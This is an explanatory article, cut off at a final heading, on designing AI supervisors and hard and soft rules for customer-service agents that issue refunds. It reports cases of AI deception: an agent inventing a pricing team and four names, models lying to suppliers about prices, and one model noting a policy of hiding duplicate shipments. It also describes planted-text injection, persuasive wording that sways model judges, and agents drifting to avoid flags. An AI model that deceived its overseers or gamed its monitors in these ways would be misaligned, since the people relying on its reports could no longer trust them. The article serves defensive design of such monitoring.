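# AI agents that supervise customer-facing AI agents: how much to review, and which rules can be manipulated

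## What a supervisory agent does and what it can see

A customer-facing agent is an AI system that talks to a company's customers and can use tools to act for the company, such as by looking up an order, paying a refund or changing a delivery address. A supervisor is an AI system that checks the customer-facing agent's messages or actions and can flag, change or stop them. Companies add supervisors because language models make mistakes and a busy agent writes far more than human staff could read. A company that installs a supervisor has to decide how much of the traffic to check carefully and how far to trust the supervisor's verdicts on text that a customer, or the agent itself, wrote.

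In this illustrative example, a retailer's agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. Each has 12 messages, six of them from the agent, so the agent sends six million messages a month. It can look up orders, issue refunds and change addresses. In 2,000 conversations a month, or one in 500, it breaks an important rule, for example by refunding an order that didn't qualify or redirecting a parcel for someone who doesn't own the account. A real retailer would struggle to state how many conversations contain such violations, because it can count only the ones that some check has found.

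### One refund, from message to payment

A customer of this retailer writes that a pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. The exchange may take less than a minute, and a supervisor could observe every stage.

1. The message arrives. A supervisor can screen it before the agent reads it, for instance for text that looks like an attempt to override the agent's instructions. All it has to go on is what the customer claims.
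2. The agent reasons. Many current models write out intermediate working before they answer. Where the model's provider makes that text available, a supervisor can read it and may learn why the agent is leaning towards a refund.
3. The agent looks up the order. It does so through a tool call, which is a structured request to another system. The answer comes from company records, meaning data that the company holds independently of the conversation, such as orders, payments and identity checks. Until now every word in the exchange has come from the customer or the agent.
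4. The agent asks for the refund with another tool call: "refund order 123, 40 dollars". Software that sits between the agent and the payment system can hold this request while a supervisor checks it, then let it through, refuse it or send it to a person.
5. The payment system pays. From here on a supervisor can detect a mistake but cannot prevent it, and the company has to try to get the money back.
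6. The agent drafts a reply to tell the customer that the refund is on its way. A supervisor can hold or rewrite the draft before the customer sees it.
7. The conversation ends, and the log holds all the messages and tool calls. Only now can a supervisor read the whole thing.

For anything that moves money, the refund request is the natural place for a barrier. It is short and contains an order number and an amount, which a program can compare with the company's records. It therefore suits a hard rule, which is a condition that ordinary code checks against recorded facts, always giving the same result for the same facts. An example is "Refund only if the order was delivered in the last 30 days and the amount is no more than the customer paid."

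The retailer cannot tell from its records whether the headphones were broken. It has the customer's account and perhaps a photograph, which a person or a model must judge. A soft rule is a condition in ordinary language that a model must judge, such as "flag conversations that seem risky" or "refund faulty goods if the customer's description is plausible". Soft rules can cover matters that no database field does, but they can be manipulated, because a change of wording can change the verdict while the facts stay the same. A typical refund policy needs both hard and soft rules, and a designer's early work is largely deciding which parts of the policy can be hard.

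A flag is a supervisor's verdict that a message, action or conversation may break a rule. The company decides separately what to do with each flag. It might block a refund, or only add the conversation to a queue for someone to read next week.

Two rates measure how accurate the flags are. The catch rate is the share of real violations that a check flags (the rest is the miss rate), and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose the retailer's supervisor reads all million conversations with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 violations and misses 200. It also flags 9,980 of the 998,000 harmless conversations, so even at these rates about 85% of the flags are false alarms. The same problem arises with any rare violation, so a supplier who quotes only a catch rate has left out the rate that determines most of the review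 queue.

### Checks before and after the fact

A supervisor can check a reply or an action before it takes effect or afterwards. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, does both and has a name for each. In Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation*, "supervisors" are the live check. They review each response as the agent generates it, verify facts, enforce policy, and steer the conversation back on course or pass it to a person. "Monitors" review every conversation and flag the ones that need attention. (In the wider sense of the word defined above, both are supervisors.)

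Sierra's monitors check four qualities by default: whether the conversation is coherent, whether the agent repeats itself, whether it keeps to verified knowledge, and whether its tone is right. Client companies can add their own monitors in plain language. According to Sierra's *Who monitors the monitors?*, a language model judges the conversation and gives a reason for each flag so that a reviewer can decide whether to act. In its retail example, a customer asks about a late order. The agent asks for the order number, then asks again after the customer points out having already given it. The customer gives up and wants to return the item. A keyword search could easily miss this exchange because the customer neither swears nor explicitly complains, but a model that reads all of it can recognise the annoyance. The monitors apply soft rules, and the default ones mostly concern service quality.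 Sierra publishes no catch rate or false-alarm rate in either account.

Sierra also does not say whether a reply waits for the verdict of the live supervisors, which run "in parallel" with the agent. This matters for refunds. If replies wait, every customer waits a little longer, but a supervisor can stop a wrong promise before it is sent. Otherwise, the customer may already have read the promise by the time a supervisor corrects it.

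Checking after the fact lets the supervisory agent see how things turned out. A customer who builds up a false story over several messages can look ordinary at the second message. A later check can also take longer and use a more capable model, because nobody is waiting for it.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) is a rare account of the two kinds of check in use together, though in mental-health coaching rather than customer service. It covers about 350,000 AI conversations over ten months. A real-time system could intervene during a conversation, an automated evaluator scored every conversation, and human reviewers selected conversations from the resulting ranking. The reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the evaluator had flagged as in the others. They were less likely to find a problem where the real-time system had also intervened,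 since in many of those cases it had already improved the conversation. The later review was then partly a review of the intervention. The fourfold difference is good evidence that the scores help identify poor conversations, but calculating the share of poor conversations the evaluator caught would require an estimate of how many it left unflagged.

Trade literature also calls a supervisory agent a "guardian agent", a term promoted by the research firm Gartner. Gartner (2025) divides guardian agents into reviewers, which check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use; monitors, which track an agent's actions for later follow-up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions as they happen. Sierra's live supervisors come closest to protectors. In February 2026 Gartner published a market guide to such products and judged that most deployments were still prototypes or pilots, according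 to an article that a security vendor contributed to The Hacker News (2026).

Microsoft has since adopted the name too. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes a team of Guardian Agents that investigate when another agent's risk score shifts, and that can recommend containment or carry it out themselves. They are meant to catch agents that overstep their authority inside a company's computer systems, which is a different task from checking whether a particular customer was entitled to 40 dollars. The emphasis on internal systems is consistent with where companies were using agents. In a Gartner poll from May 2025, 52% of 125 respondents named internal administration as the main use, and 23% named customer-facing work.

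### How call centres supervised people

Long before AI handled any customer service, companies checked their employees' work by sampling it. In *Too Much, Too Little, Too Late*, industry analyst Jacobs (2026) puts the old norm at about 2% of calls, with a handful picked at random for each employee every month. Jacobs criticizes the practice as "QA tourism" (QA stands for quality assurance). *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) gives a typical figure of under 5%.

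The stakes are higher in emergency calls than in retail, but *LogiDebrief* (2025) reports that manual review at the local level reached only 3.32% of 9-1-1 calls, about 2,000 to 2,300 a month. Each review took 11.5 minutes on average, for a total of roughly 400 hours a month.

Sampling did suit part of its purpose, because score sheets covered employee habits, such as greeting the customer or acknowledging the concern, that show up in a few calls. An AI agent is in one respect even easier to sample than a staff of people, because it is a single system. If the retailer's agent misreads the returns policy, it will probably do so in thousands of conversations, and a random 2% sample (20,000 conversations) will include plenty of examples.

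But the same 20,000 conversations would contain only about 40 of the month's 2,000 rare violations, and nobody would read the other 1,960. A trick that worked on the agent 20 times a month would appear in the sample in only about one month out of three. Software vendors have responded with analysis of every interaction, which Jacobs regards as the opposite extreme. Its cost depends on how carefully each interaction is read.

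### Who answers for what the agent says

A company that skips these checks still faces the consequences. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a chatbot on the airline's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It said customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement fares, which ruled out applications after travel.

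Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

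The dates in this case are useful for deciding where to put a supervisor, although the sum was small and a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Moffatt booked the outbound flight on the day of the chat and the return flight five days later. Holding the chatbot's reply for a check before it was sent could have prevented the whole loss. An overnight review of the transcript that prompted a correction would have come too late for the first booking but in time for the second, which made up about half the loss. The claim was based only on what the chatbot wrote and involved no tool call.

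Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), also tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even when another company designed or supplies the agent. Businesses that breach consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance itself is not legally binding.

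For refunds, the CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review exchanges with customers regularly and check that the agent's decisions reflect the nature of each request and the applicable time limits and amounts. It also wants a human in the loop, so a company that left all the checking to an AI supervisor would not meet the guidance. The CMA lets the retailer decide how many of its million conversations that person should read and how to choose them.

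## Writing and enforcing hard rules

A clause of a written refund policy can be a hard rule if company records contain every fact needed to apply it, its author can state the condition completely, and the action it governs passes through code. Otherwise, a model or a person has to judge at least part of the clause.

The retailer's policy might contain these six clauses:

| Clause | Facts in company records? | Condition complete? | Action passes through code? | Result |
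|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only within 30 days of delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard |
| Never refund more than the customer paid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard |
| Return the money to the original payment method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard |
| After 30 days, refund faulty goods under the one-year guarantee if the customer's description is plausible | Dates and price only | Except for "plausible" | Yes | Part hard, part soft |
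| Offer a goodwill payment in exceptional circumstances | Some | No | Yes | Soft |
| Do not promise a refund before the payment system accepts it | Yes | No, "promise" needs judgment | No, it governs wording | Soft |

The clause on faulty goods is worth splitting. Code can check the guarantee period and the price, and a model or a person then judges the customer's description of the fault only if those checks pass. This limits how much a customer can gain by lying. Someone who invents a fault in 40-dollar headphones bought last spring can get 40 dollars, but would get nothing for a pair bought three years ago, because that claim fails the guarantee check regardless of the description.

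*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM, 2025) describes a system that automates this kind of sorting for an airline's policy. The paper splits one passage on cancellations into three checks: a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight; otherwise, the cheaper tickets need travel insurance; and the customer must confirm before the agent cancels anything. The system also sets aside any clause that it can't verify from the tool call, the conversation or earlier tool calls, with an explanation for a human expert. A designer can use these clauses as a first list of soft rules.

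Sometimes a company can make a clause hard by changing how it collects a fact. "Get the customer's agreement before refunding to store credit" is soft if the customer agrees by typing a reply, because a reply like "fine, I suppose" needs interpretation. If the customer instead presses a button beneath the exact amount, the company has a record that code can check. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ties each confirmation to one exact action and lets the agent use it once, so agreement to one change can't authorise another. In the paper's experiments, a model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced wrong confirmations, so the results don't measure how well a real button would work.

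### A refund rule in code

Code for the clauses on time, amount and destination could look like this. It also checks that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, which the policy's author probably took for granted.

```
when the agent requests refund(order_id, amount):
    order = company_records.find(order_id)

    if order is missing or order.delivery_date is missing:
        refuse "No delivery on record"
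    if order.customer is not the signed-in customer:
        refuse "Order belongs to another account"
    if today - order.delivery_date > 30 days:
        refuse "More than 30 days since delivery"
    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
        refuse "Amount is outside the unrefunded balance"

    add amount to order.refunded
    pay amount to order.original_payment_method
```

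The program sits between the agent and the payment system, and only the program holds the payment credentials. If it refuses a payment, no model should be able to override the refusal, however confident its verdict. The agent must also have no other way to move money, such as a general tool for editing orders. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) state the same two conditions for their own system. It must intercept every relevant action before the action takes effect, and the facts it receives must be accurate.

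The agent supplies an order number and an amount, and the program looks up everything else. If the courier delivered order 123 twelve days ago and the customer paid 40 dollars, a request to refund 40 dollars passes. If the customer later persuades the agent to request a second refund, the program rejects it because the unrefunded balance is zero. The agent can't send the money to a different card because the request has no field for one.

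The program has to refuse a refund when the delivery date is missing. A carelessly written check that only rejects deliveries more than 30 days old would let the request through. The program also has to record the refund before it pays, because payment systems sometimes time out without reporting whether the money went, and an agent that tries again could pay twice. Sankar and colleagues block an action when data is missing, and they keep an action with an unknown outcome on record as if it had happened.

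### Why the verdict is predictable

A customer can write that a manager has approved the refund, that the parcel came yesterday, or that a lawyer is standing by, but none of these claims changes the delivery date in the database. The customer may still persuade the agent to request the refund, but the program will reject the request.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this separation in a simulated bank by planting text in material the agent would read, including false claims that the account holder had requested and approved a payment. Without hard rules, the attacker succeeded in 50 of 144 runs. With them, the attacker never succeeded, although the agent tried to do what the attacker wanted in 61 runs. But in seven runs the agent instead paid somebody already in the account's history, which the rules allowed.

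That experiment applies only partly to refunds. The bank's user was honest and the attack came through documents, so the rules could treat the user's words as evidence. A retailer's customer may be lying, and a refund rule that accepted the customer's words as facts would not protect the retailer from that.

The refund program has five possible outcomes, four refusals and a payment, and an engineer can test each one. A few more tests cover the boundaries between day 30 and day 31 and between $40.00 and $40.01. The results stay the same until somebody changes the code. A support agent described on freeCodeCamp also uses an ordinary function to decide which customer requests should go to a person, and fifteen tests cover all its branches. But some of the function's inputs are risk labels that a language model assigns after reading the customer's message. Rewording the message can change the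 label and therefore the route, so a customer can still manipulate the rule as a whole even though the function is plain code.

A refusal under a hard rule can also include the reason. The agent can then tell the customer, for example, that the order arrived 41 days ago and the limit is 30, and look at the guarantee instead. Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with refusals that named the failed rule and gave a hint. Explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that the agent later completed after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. The share stayed low partly because the policy forbade many of the refused actions outright.

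### Where hard rules go wrong

A rule covers only the actions its author thought of. If the retailer's agent can also issue store credit or send a replacement, the refund program doesn't check either action. It also doesn't catch the agent wrongly turning a customer away. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own system, because a check that runs before a tool call can't detect a call that the agent should have made but didn't. Customers wrongly turned away would not appear in the retailer's log of refusals.

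Other deserving customers have their requests checked against the rule and fail. One was in hospital when the parcel came and opened it on day 35. Another never received the parcel, because the courier left it next door 31 days ago and recorded a delivery. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in their airline tests. Under the policy, customers can't modify basic economy flights, so the code based on it blocked the tool for changing flights on those bookings. The agent needed the same tool to upgrade the cabin on unchanged flights, so the code also blocked upgrades that the policy permits. A company can reduce the harm by sending some refusals to a person with authority to make exceptions.

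A third weakness is that a rule may depend on data the customer supplied. The retailer's database may have a "reason for return" field containing the word "faulty", but if the customer chose that word from a menu, the company has only stored a claim. In the rules Palumbo and colleagues wrote for simulated customer service, the retail rules use facts such as an order's original payment method. Some of the airline rules, however, extract the customer's stated reason for cancelling, and a customer who learns which reasons qualify can state one of those. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns an airline policy into 86 questions for a reviewing model to answer, and one of them has the same weakness. The model must determine whether the customer booked within 24 hours, the airline cancelled, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. An airline can look up the first three, but for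 the reason it often has only the customer's word. The instructions for writing the questions do give facts from tool results preference over the user's claims.

Designers can fix this by tracing each field back to whoever filled it in. A warehouse scan showing that the headphones came back is much better evidence than a menu choice, though it takes several days to arrive.

### Requests just under a limit

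Customers can exploit a limit by keeping their requests just below it. Suppose the retailer pays claims of up to 50 dollars for missing items without asking for evidence, because investigating these claims costs more than they are worth. A customer who discovers this can claim 49 dollars on one order after another, and every claim will satisfy the rule.

In the simulated bank in Yu and colleagues, planted text led an agent to make four payments of 10,000 dollars each to a payee already in the account's history. Each payment satisfied the rules, which did not cover the total of the four.

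A running total for each customer closes this gap. For claims without evidence, the retailer could add the following check before the payment:

```
recent = this customer's claims without evidence,
         paid or pending, in the last 90 days

if recent + amount > 100 dollars:
    hold the refund and send it to a person
```

The customer's first two claims total 98 dollars. The third would bring the total to 147, so a person sees all three. Without a limit on the total, the possible loss would grow with every order, but the limit means one account can take at most 100 dollars in any 90 days before a person checks its claims.

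The total has to include pending refunds, or a customer could send five claims at once and have the program compare each with the same outdated total. It should leave out returns that the warehouse has received, since a customer who orders shoes in three sizes and sends back two pairs has done nothing wrong. Someone who opens a new account for every claim starts from zero each time, so the retailer may want to keep totals by payment card and delivery address as well. Members of one household will then share a total, which is a good reason for the check to refer claims to a person instead of refusing them.

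### When precision is worth its cost

Each new exception or running total makes the policy more precise but takes time to write. Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule such as "no faster than 55 miles an hour" settles what the law requires before anyone drives, while a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" leaves a court to decide afterwards. Kaplow (1992) compares their costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules generally cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply in each case, so a rule is the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

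Whether a hard rule saves money depends heavily on how often it applies. As an illustration, if writing and testing a rule costs 3,000 dollars and a person's decision costs 3 dollars, the rule pays for itself after 1,000 cases. If the 30-day limit applies to 50,000 refund requests a month, it pays for itself within a day. A rule about flood-damaged goods, with ten cases a year, would take a century, so the retailer would do better to have a person decide those cases. If flood claims become common, the retailer can reconsider and base a rule on its record of past decisions.

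Kaplow also separates when a rule is set from how detailed it is. The 30-day rule works badly for the customer who was in hospital because it is simple, but a rule set in advance can include as many exceptions as its author is willing to write. "Thirty days, or sixty if the courier left the parcel with a neighbour" is still a hard rule, provided the courier records where it left the parcel.

Kaplow's distinction doesn't exactly match the one between hard and soft rules. "No refund if the customer says they dropped the item" is precise and fixed in advance, yet a model has to read the conversation to apply it. Writing a precise rule can therefore be worthwhile even when code can't check it.

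### Rules that permit more than their author meant

Hard rules can give predictable verdicts that are still bad. The best figures on this come from coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands on a developer's computer, and the developer can write rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule that allowed any command at all. Another 43% had rules that were essentially equivalent, such as one allowing any command that runs Python code.

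A rule that lets an agent run Python permits nearly anything, even though it names only one program, because Python can run whatever code it receives, including code that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. When Anthropic introduced an automated check on commands, it had to suspend such broad rules while the check was running, because the commands they allowed would otherwise have skipped it.

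The retailer could make the same mistake with a tool called "update order". If a rule lets the agent use it freely so that customers can correct a misspelt street name, the agent may also be able to change the price, the recipient and the payment status. A narrower tool that changes only the delivery address, and only before dispatch, is safer because a badly written rule would allow far fewer unintended changes.

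The percentages themselves don't apply to rules for customer-facing agents. Developers often write permission rules in the middle of a task to stop the prompts, and they bear much of the risk themselves, whereas a company's refund rules usually come from somebody whose job is to limit refunds. The figures are still evidence that people who understand software well write rules that allow far more than the wording suggests, and that nothing in normal use alerts them to it. An assessor should identify the most expensive action each rule would allow.

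### Turning a written policy into code

Several research groups have used language models to translate whole policies into checks on tool calls. Most have tested these checks on τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has a written policy and a set of tools. The score depends mainly on whether the company's database is correct at the end of the conversation.

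The systems differ mostly in how they guard against bad translations. Zwerdling and colleagues have a model write tests from examples of allowed and forbidden requests, then write code and revise it until the tests pass or the attempts run out. The fully automatic process produced code that passed an average of 75% of 61 separate handwritten tests, so it needed more work before anyone relied on it. (Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a tool for building agents that already offers this method.) Yu and colleagues let the model choose only from a fixed list of conditions, and a program then repairs or discards rules that could never work. Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog, a language for querying databases, and check that every policy clause has a matching rule and vice versa. Sankar and colleagues had people correct the model's draft by hand. They also proved mathematically that their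 program applies the corrected rules exactly as written, but the proof doesn't show that the rules match the policy.

The table gives the average share of tasks that the agents completed in a single attempt.

| Experiment | Tasks | Agents | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwerdling and colleagues | 22 airline tasks with a forbidden request | Original benchmark agent | 45.0% | 68.5% |
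| Palumbo and colleagues | 50 airline tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | 114 retail tasks | The same three | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | 50 airline tasks | One small open model | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 114 retail tasks | The same model | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Sankar and colleagues | 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks | Five small open models | 72.7% | 70.9% |

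Code checks can raise task completion because a forbidden change to a booking usually counts as a failed task. If the program refuses the change, the agent can still try something else. On the airline tasks where Palumbo and colleagues' system blocked at least one action, completion was 31 points higher than without the checks. The two small declines in the table could be due to chance. So could the 8.4-point airline gain in Yu and colleagues, although that gain became statistically clear when they required success in two, three or four attempts at the same task.

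Yu and colleagues report the most informative compliance figures, because they measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. The share of the agent's changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The starting figures depend on a strict reading that requires a separate confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the drops are from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer.

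Sankar and colleagues report that agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without their system and none with it. The zero is less impressive than it looks because they used the same rules to block calls and to count violations. They also had a model judge the conversations against the full written policy, including clauses they hadn't put into code. It found violations in 9.7% of conversations without the system and 6.5% with it. Some of those verdicts were wrong, but this smaller improvement is probably closer to what a company would see across its whole policy.

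Translation errors are common and can be serious. Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer because the rules couldn't work as written. One rule required customers to prove their identity before the agent used any tool, including the tools that establish identity, so every conversation would have stalled at the start. The system also missed some clauses entirely, and two of these accounted for 21 of the 40 retail violations that remained. One of the two, which governed where a refund may go, is among the easiest clauses in the retailer's policy to put into code, so somebody should check the finished rules against the policy line by line.

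Testing new rules on old conversations before enforcing them will catch some of the rest. In a telecom policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became the opposite rule, a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. When Yu and colleagues ran this rule on recorded conversations that had ended well, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. The retailer could run the same test on last month's refunds with very little computing time, because each check takes microseconds.

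How much hard rules can hurt an agent depends partly on how well it performs without them. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) retested the IBM method on all 50 airline tasks and measured the share that an agent completed in all four attempts. The checks raised this share from 46% to 52% for GPT 5.4 but lowered it from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the checks, Sonnet completed one more of the 24 tasks where it should refuse, but eight fewer of the 26 where it should make a change, because the code blocked legitimate actions.

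Kang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, in which a model reads the conversation before each change, and Sonnet reached 78% with it. They say the code they tested received no chat history, but Zwerdling and colleagues list it among the code's inputs, so the two groups may not have tested quite the same thing. When Yu and colleagues built their own version of the rival method, it completed about as many tasks as their hard rules did but made conversations take 74% longer.

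Code cannot enforce some of the policy. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as dependent on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A program can check the earlier results in a log, so fewer than 29 need a reader, but some still do, such as whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer understood the price. Checks on tool calls also don't cover what the agent tells people. Air Canada's chatbot would have passed all such checks because it called no tool. In a separate set of simulated attacks by Sankar and colleagues, attacks that did harm through the wording of a reply succeeded in 30% of customer-service and travel conversations with the checks, against 41% without them.

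## Writing soft rules, and how their verdicts can be manipulated

A customer-facing agent can do harm through what it says, and a company needs soft rules to catch this kind of harm. For example, a model that compared the Air Canada chatbot's answer with the airline's page on bereavement fares could have detected the contradiction.

Hard rules also miss signs of distress. A customer cancelling a large order may say they have lost their job and see no point in anything any more. The order system records only the cancellation, so an agent that cheerfully offers 10% off to keep the sale has broken no rule that code could check.

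For refunds, the main use of soft rules is to catch suspicious stories. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) reports a café's complaint that a customer used an AI-generated photograph to claim a refund. A café's records can show what it sent and what the customer paid, but someone has to look at the photograph to suspect that it is fake. The retailer with the broken headphones has the same problem.

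### From "flag risky conversations" to a usable rule

The retailer's first attempt at a soft rule might be "flag risky conversations". Supervisors will apply this inconsistently because it doesn't name the risk. One model may flag every angry customer, while another passes a polite customer whose story has changed twice. The retailer should write a separate rule for each kind of harm, since a distressed customer needs a kind reply and a doubtful refund needs a closer look at the order. The rule for doubtful refunds could look like this:

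```
RULE: refund based on an inconsistent story

Apply this rule when the agent has requested or promised a refund.

Flag the conversation if either condition holds:
  A. The customer changed the story on a point that affects the
     refund: what was wrong, when the parcel came, or whether it
     came at all.
  B. The customer's story conflicts with a company record.

Do not flag customers merely because they are angry, write badly,
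ask twice or want a discount.

Flag:         "It never arrived", and later "it arrived broken".
Do not flag:  "It's broken", and later "the left side is silent".
              The customer has added detail to the same complaint.

Evidence for A: quote both statements, with message numbers.
Evidence for B: quote the statement, and name the record and
its value.
If you find no conflict under B, name the records you compared.
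If a record is missing, answer "cannot tell".
```

The two examples are close to the boundary because a model needs little help with obvious cases, such as a customer who admits to fraud. The list of things to ignore protects customers who write in a second language or have lost patience.

Requiring evidence makes part of the verdict checkable. Ordinary code can confirm that the quoted words appear in the numbered message and that the record has the stated value, so the supervisor can't support a flag with an invented quotation. A person reviewing the flag can also go straight to the two statements. The requirement does less to prevent missed violations, because a supervisor that overlooks a violation doesn't have to quote anything, so it must name the records it compared even when it finds no conflict.

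The rule is still soft. If a customer first writes that the parcel never arrived, and later writes that a neighbour had it and the headphones are broken, a model has to decide whether the customer changed their story or learned something new.

### What makes a verdict manipulable

A hard rule's verdict is a function of recorded facts. If *r* stands for the company's records, then

verdict = *f*(*r*).

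A soft rule has more inputs:

verdict = *g*(*r*, *c*, *a*),

where *c* is what the customer wrote and *a* is what the agent wrote, including its replies, notes and stated reasons. The supervisor is therefore judging the customer and the agent partly on text that they produced themselves. The rule is manipulable if a change in *c* or *a* can change the verdict while what actually happened stays the same.

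A designer can't remove the text from the inputs, because it may be the only record of the fault in the headphones. But text can mislead a supervisor in two ways. First, a customer who dropped the headphones may say that they arrived broken, and even a careful human reviewer might believe this, since nothing in the records contradicts it. Second, a customer can make the same claim more persuasive with a confident tone, a professional title or a long, orderly account. A good judge would ignore these, because they don't make it more likely that the headphones arrived broken.

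The effect of presentation also harms honest customers, because someone who explains a genuine claim badly may be refused a refund that a fluent liar would get.

### How far wording moves model judges

Maths problems are a good way to test whether presentation affects a model's scoring, because persuasive language can't make a wrong solution correct. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 models by adding such language to solutions from six sets of maths problems. All 14 were notably susceptible and frequently gave incorrect solutions inflated scores. A refund supervisor has a harder task in one respect, because a customer's account mixes relevant facts and irrelevant details in the same sentence, while the persuasive part of a maths solution is obviously irrelevant.

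Wording can have this effect without being manipulative. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images, varying the accompanying explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judgments, on average, about as much as deliberate persuasion did. This matters for supervision because customer-facing agents routinely explain their actions. An agent that has misread the returns policy will still write a plausible reason for the refund, and a supervisor may accept the refund because of it.

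The researchers also used a statistical method called signal detection theory to separate two effects an explanation can have on a judge. It can make the judge more lenient, so that it accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. It can also make the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A retailer whose supervisor gives risk scores can correct for leniency by flagging at a lower score, but this doesn't correct for the second effect, because a lower threshold then adds false alarms faster than it catches violations.

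Earlier studies listed in the same paper found that the order, length and stated source or date of answers can sway model judges, and that these judges tend to favour their own output. This self-preference is a reason for caution when a company uses the same model as both agent and supervisor.

For some soft rules, nobody can say which verdict is correct. Two sensible managers could disagree about whether a late birthday present deserves a goodwill payment. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in legal decisions. It identifies advocates who are typically more or less convincing, gives a model arguments by each, and measures how far the model's decisions follow the advocate instead of the law and the facts. The retailer can test goodwill payments in a similar way, by submitting two descriptions of the same late parcel.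 If one earns 20 dollars and the other earns nothing, the wording decided the outcome, whichever verdict was better.

These experiments used maths, images and legal argument, so a retailer can't use them to estimate how many refunds it would lose. But given their results, it isn't safe to assume that a supervisor will ignore irrelevant wording.

### Three routes to a favourable verdict

The most obvious way to manipulate a verdict is through what the customer says, and much of this pressure will be ordinary bargaining. Staff at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager, told the news site Sources that the most consistent thing customers do is barter and ask for discounts (*What happens when AI runs a store*). Customers can also keep trying, because an agent will usually answer the fiftieth request as readily as the first. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success,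 a customer who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

An agent can also influence the verdict through its account of events. A supervisor often learns what happened from a summary the agent wrote, or from the agent's assurance that it checked something. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, found agents inventing this kind of information. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an employee asking an agent who made sure its prices were fair. The agent described a pricing and finance team and said at least two of its roles reviewed every price change. No such team existed, but the agent supplied four names when the employee asked for them.

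A supervisor that read only those replies would have been told of a control that didn't exist. But the agent's intermediate working showed it making up the names, so a supervisor that could read that working had a good chance of catching the invention. Andon Labs ran supervisors alongside its agents, but to save money it gave them short, overlapping stretches of messages. It acknowledges that these supervisors often could not verify whether an agent was telling the truth. It also periodically had a reasoning model read longer stretches of the history.

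Newer models also write false accounts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers a simulation in which each model ran a vending machine for a year and tried to make as much money as possible. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed deliberate invention. These lies went to suppliers, and an agent that bluffs in a negotiation won't necessarily mislead its own supervisor. But a supervisor that relied on its emails to suppliers for price information would have had the wrong prices.

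The remaining route is that customers and agents gradually learn what avoids a flag. Customers rephrase a refused claim and tell one another what worked. An agent's behaviour can also drift towards avoiding flags without anyone intending it.

Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's 2,000 monthly violations come with no explanation, and the supervisor catches 90% of them. The other 1,000 come with a plausible explanation, and it catches 40%. The retailer traces each violation it catches and removes the cause. That leaves 700 violations the next month, 600 of them with a plausible explanation. The supervisor's overall catch rate has fallen from 65% to 47%, although the supervisor itself hasn't changed. Training the agent on conversations that received no flag, or keeping whichever instructions produce the fewest flags, would have a similar effect.

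Agents that keep notes can carry a habit forward themselves. In the vending simulation, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

### Agents that flag their own conversations

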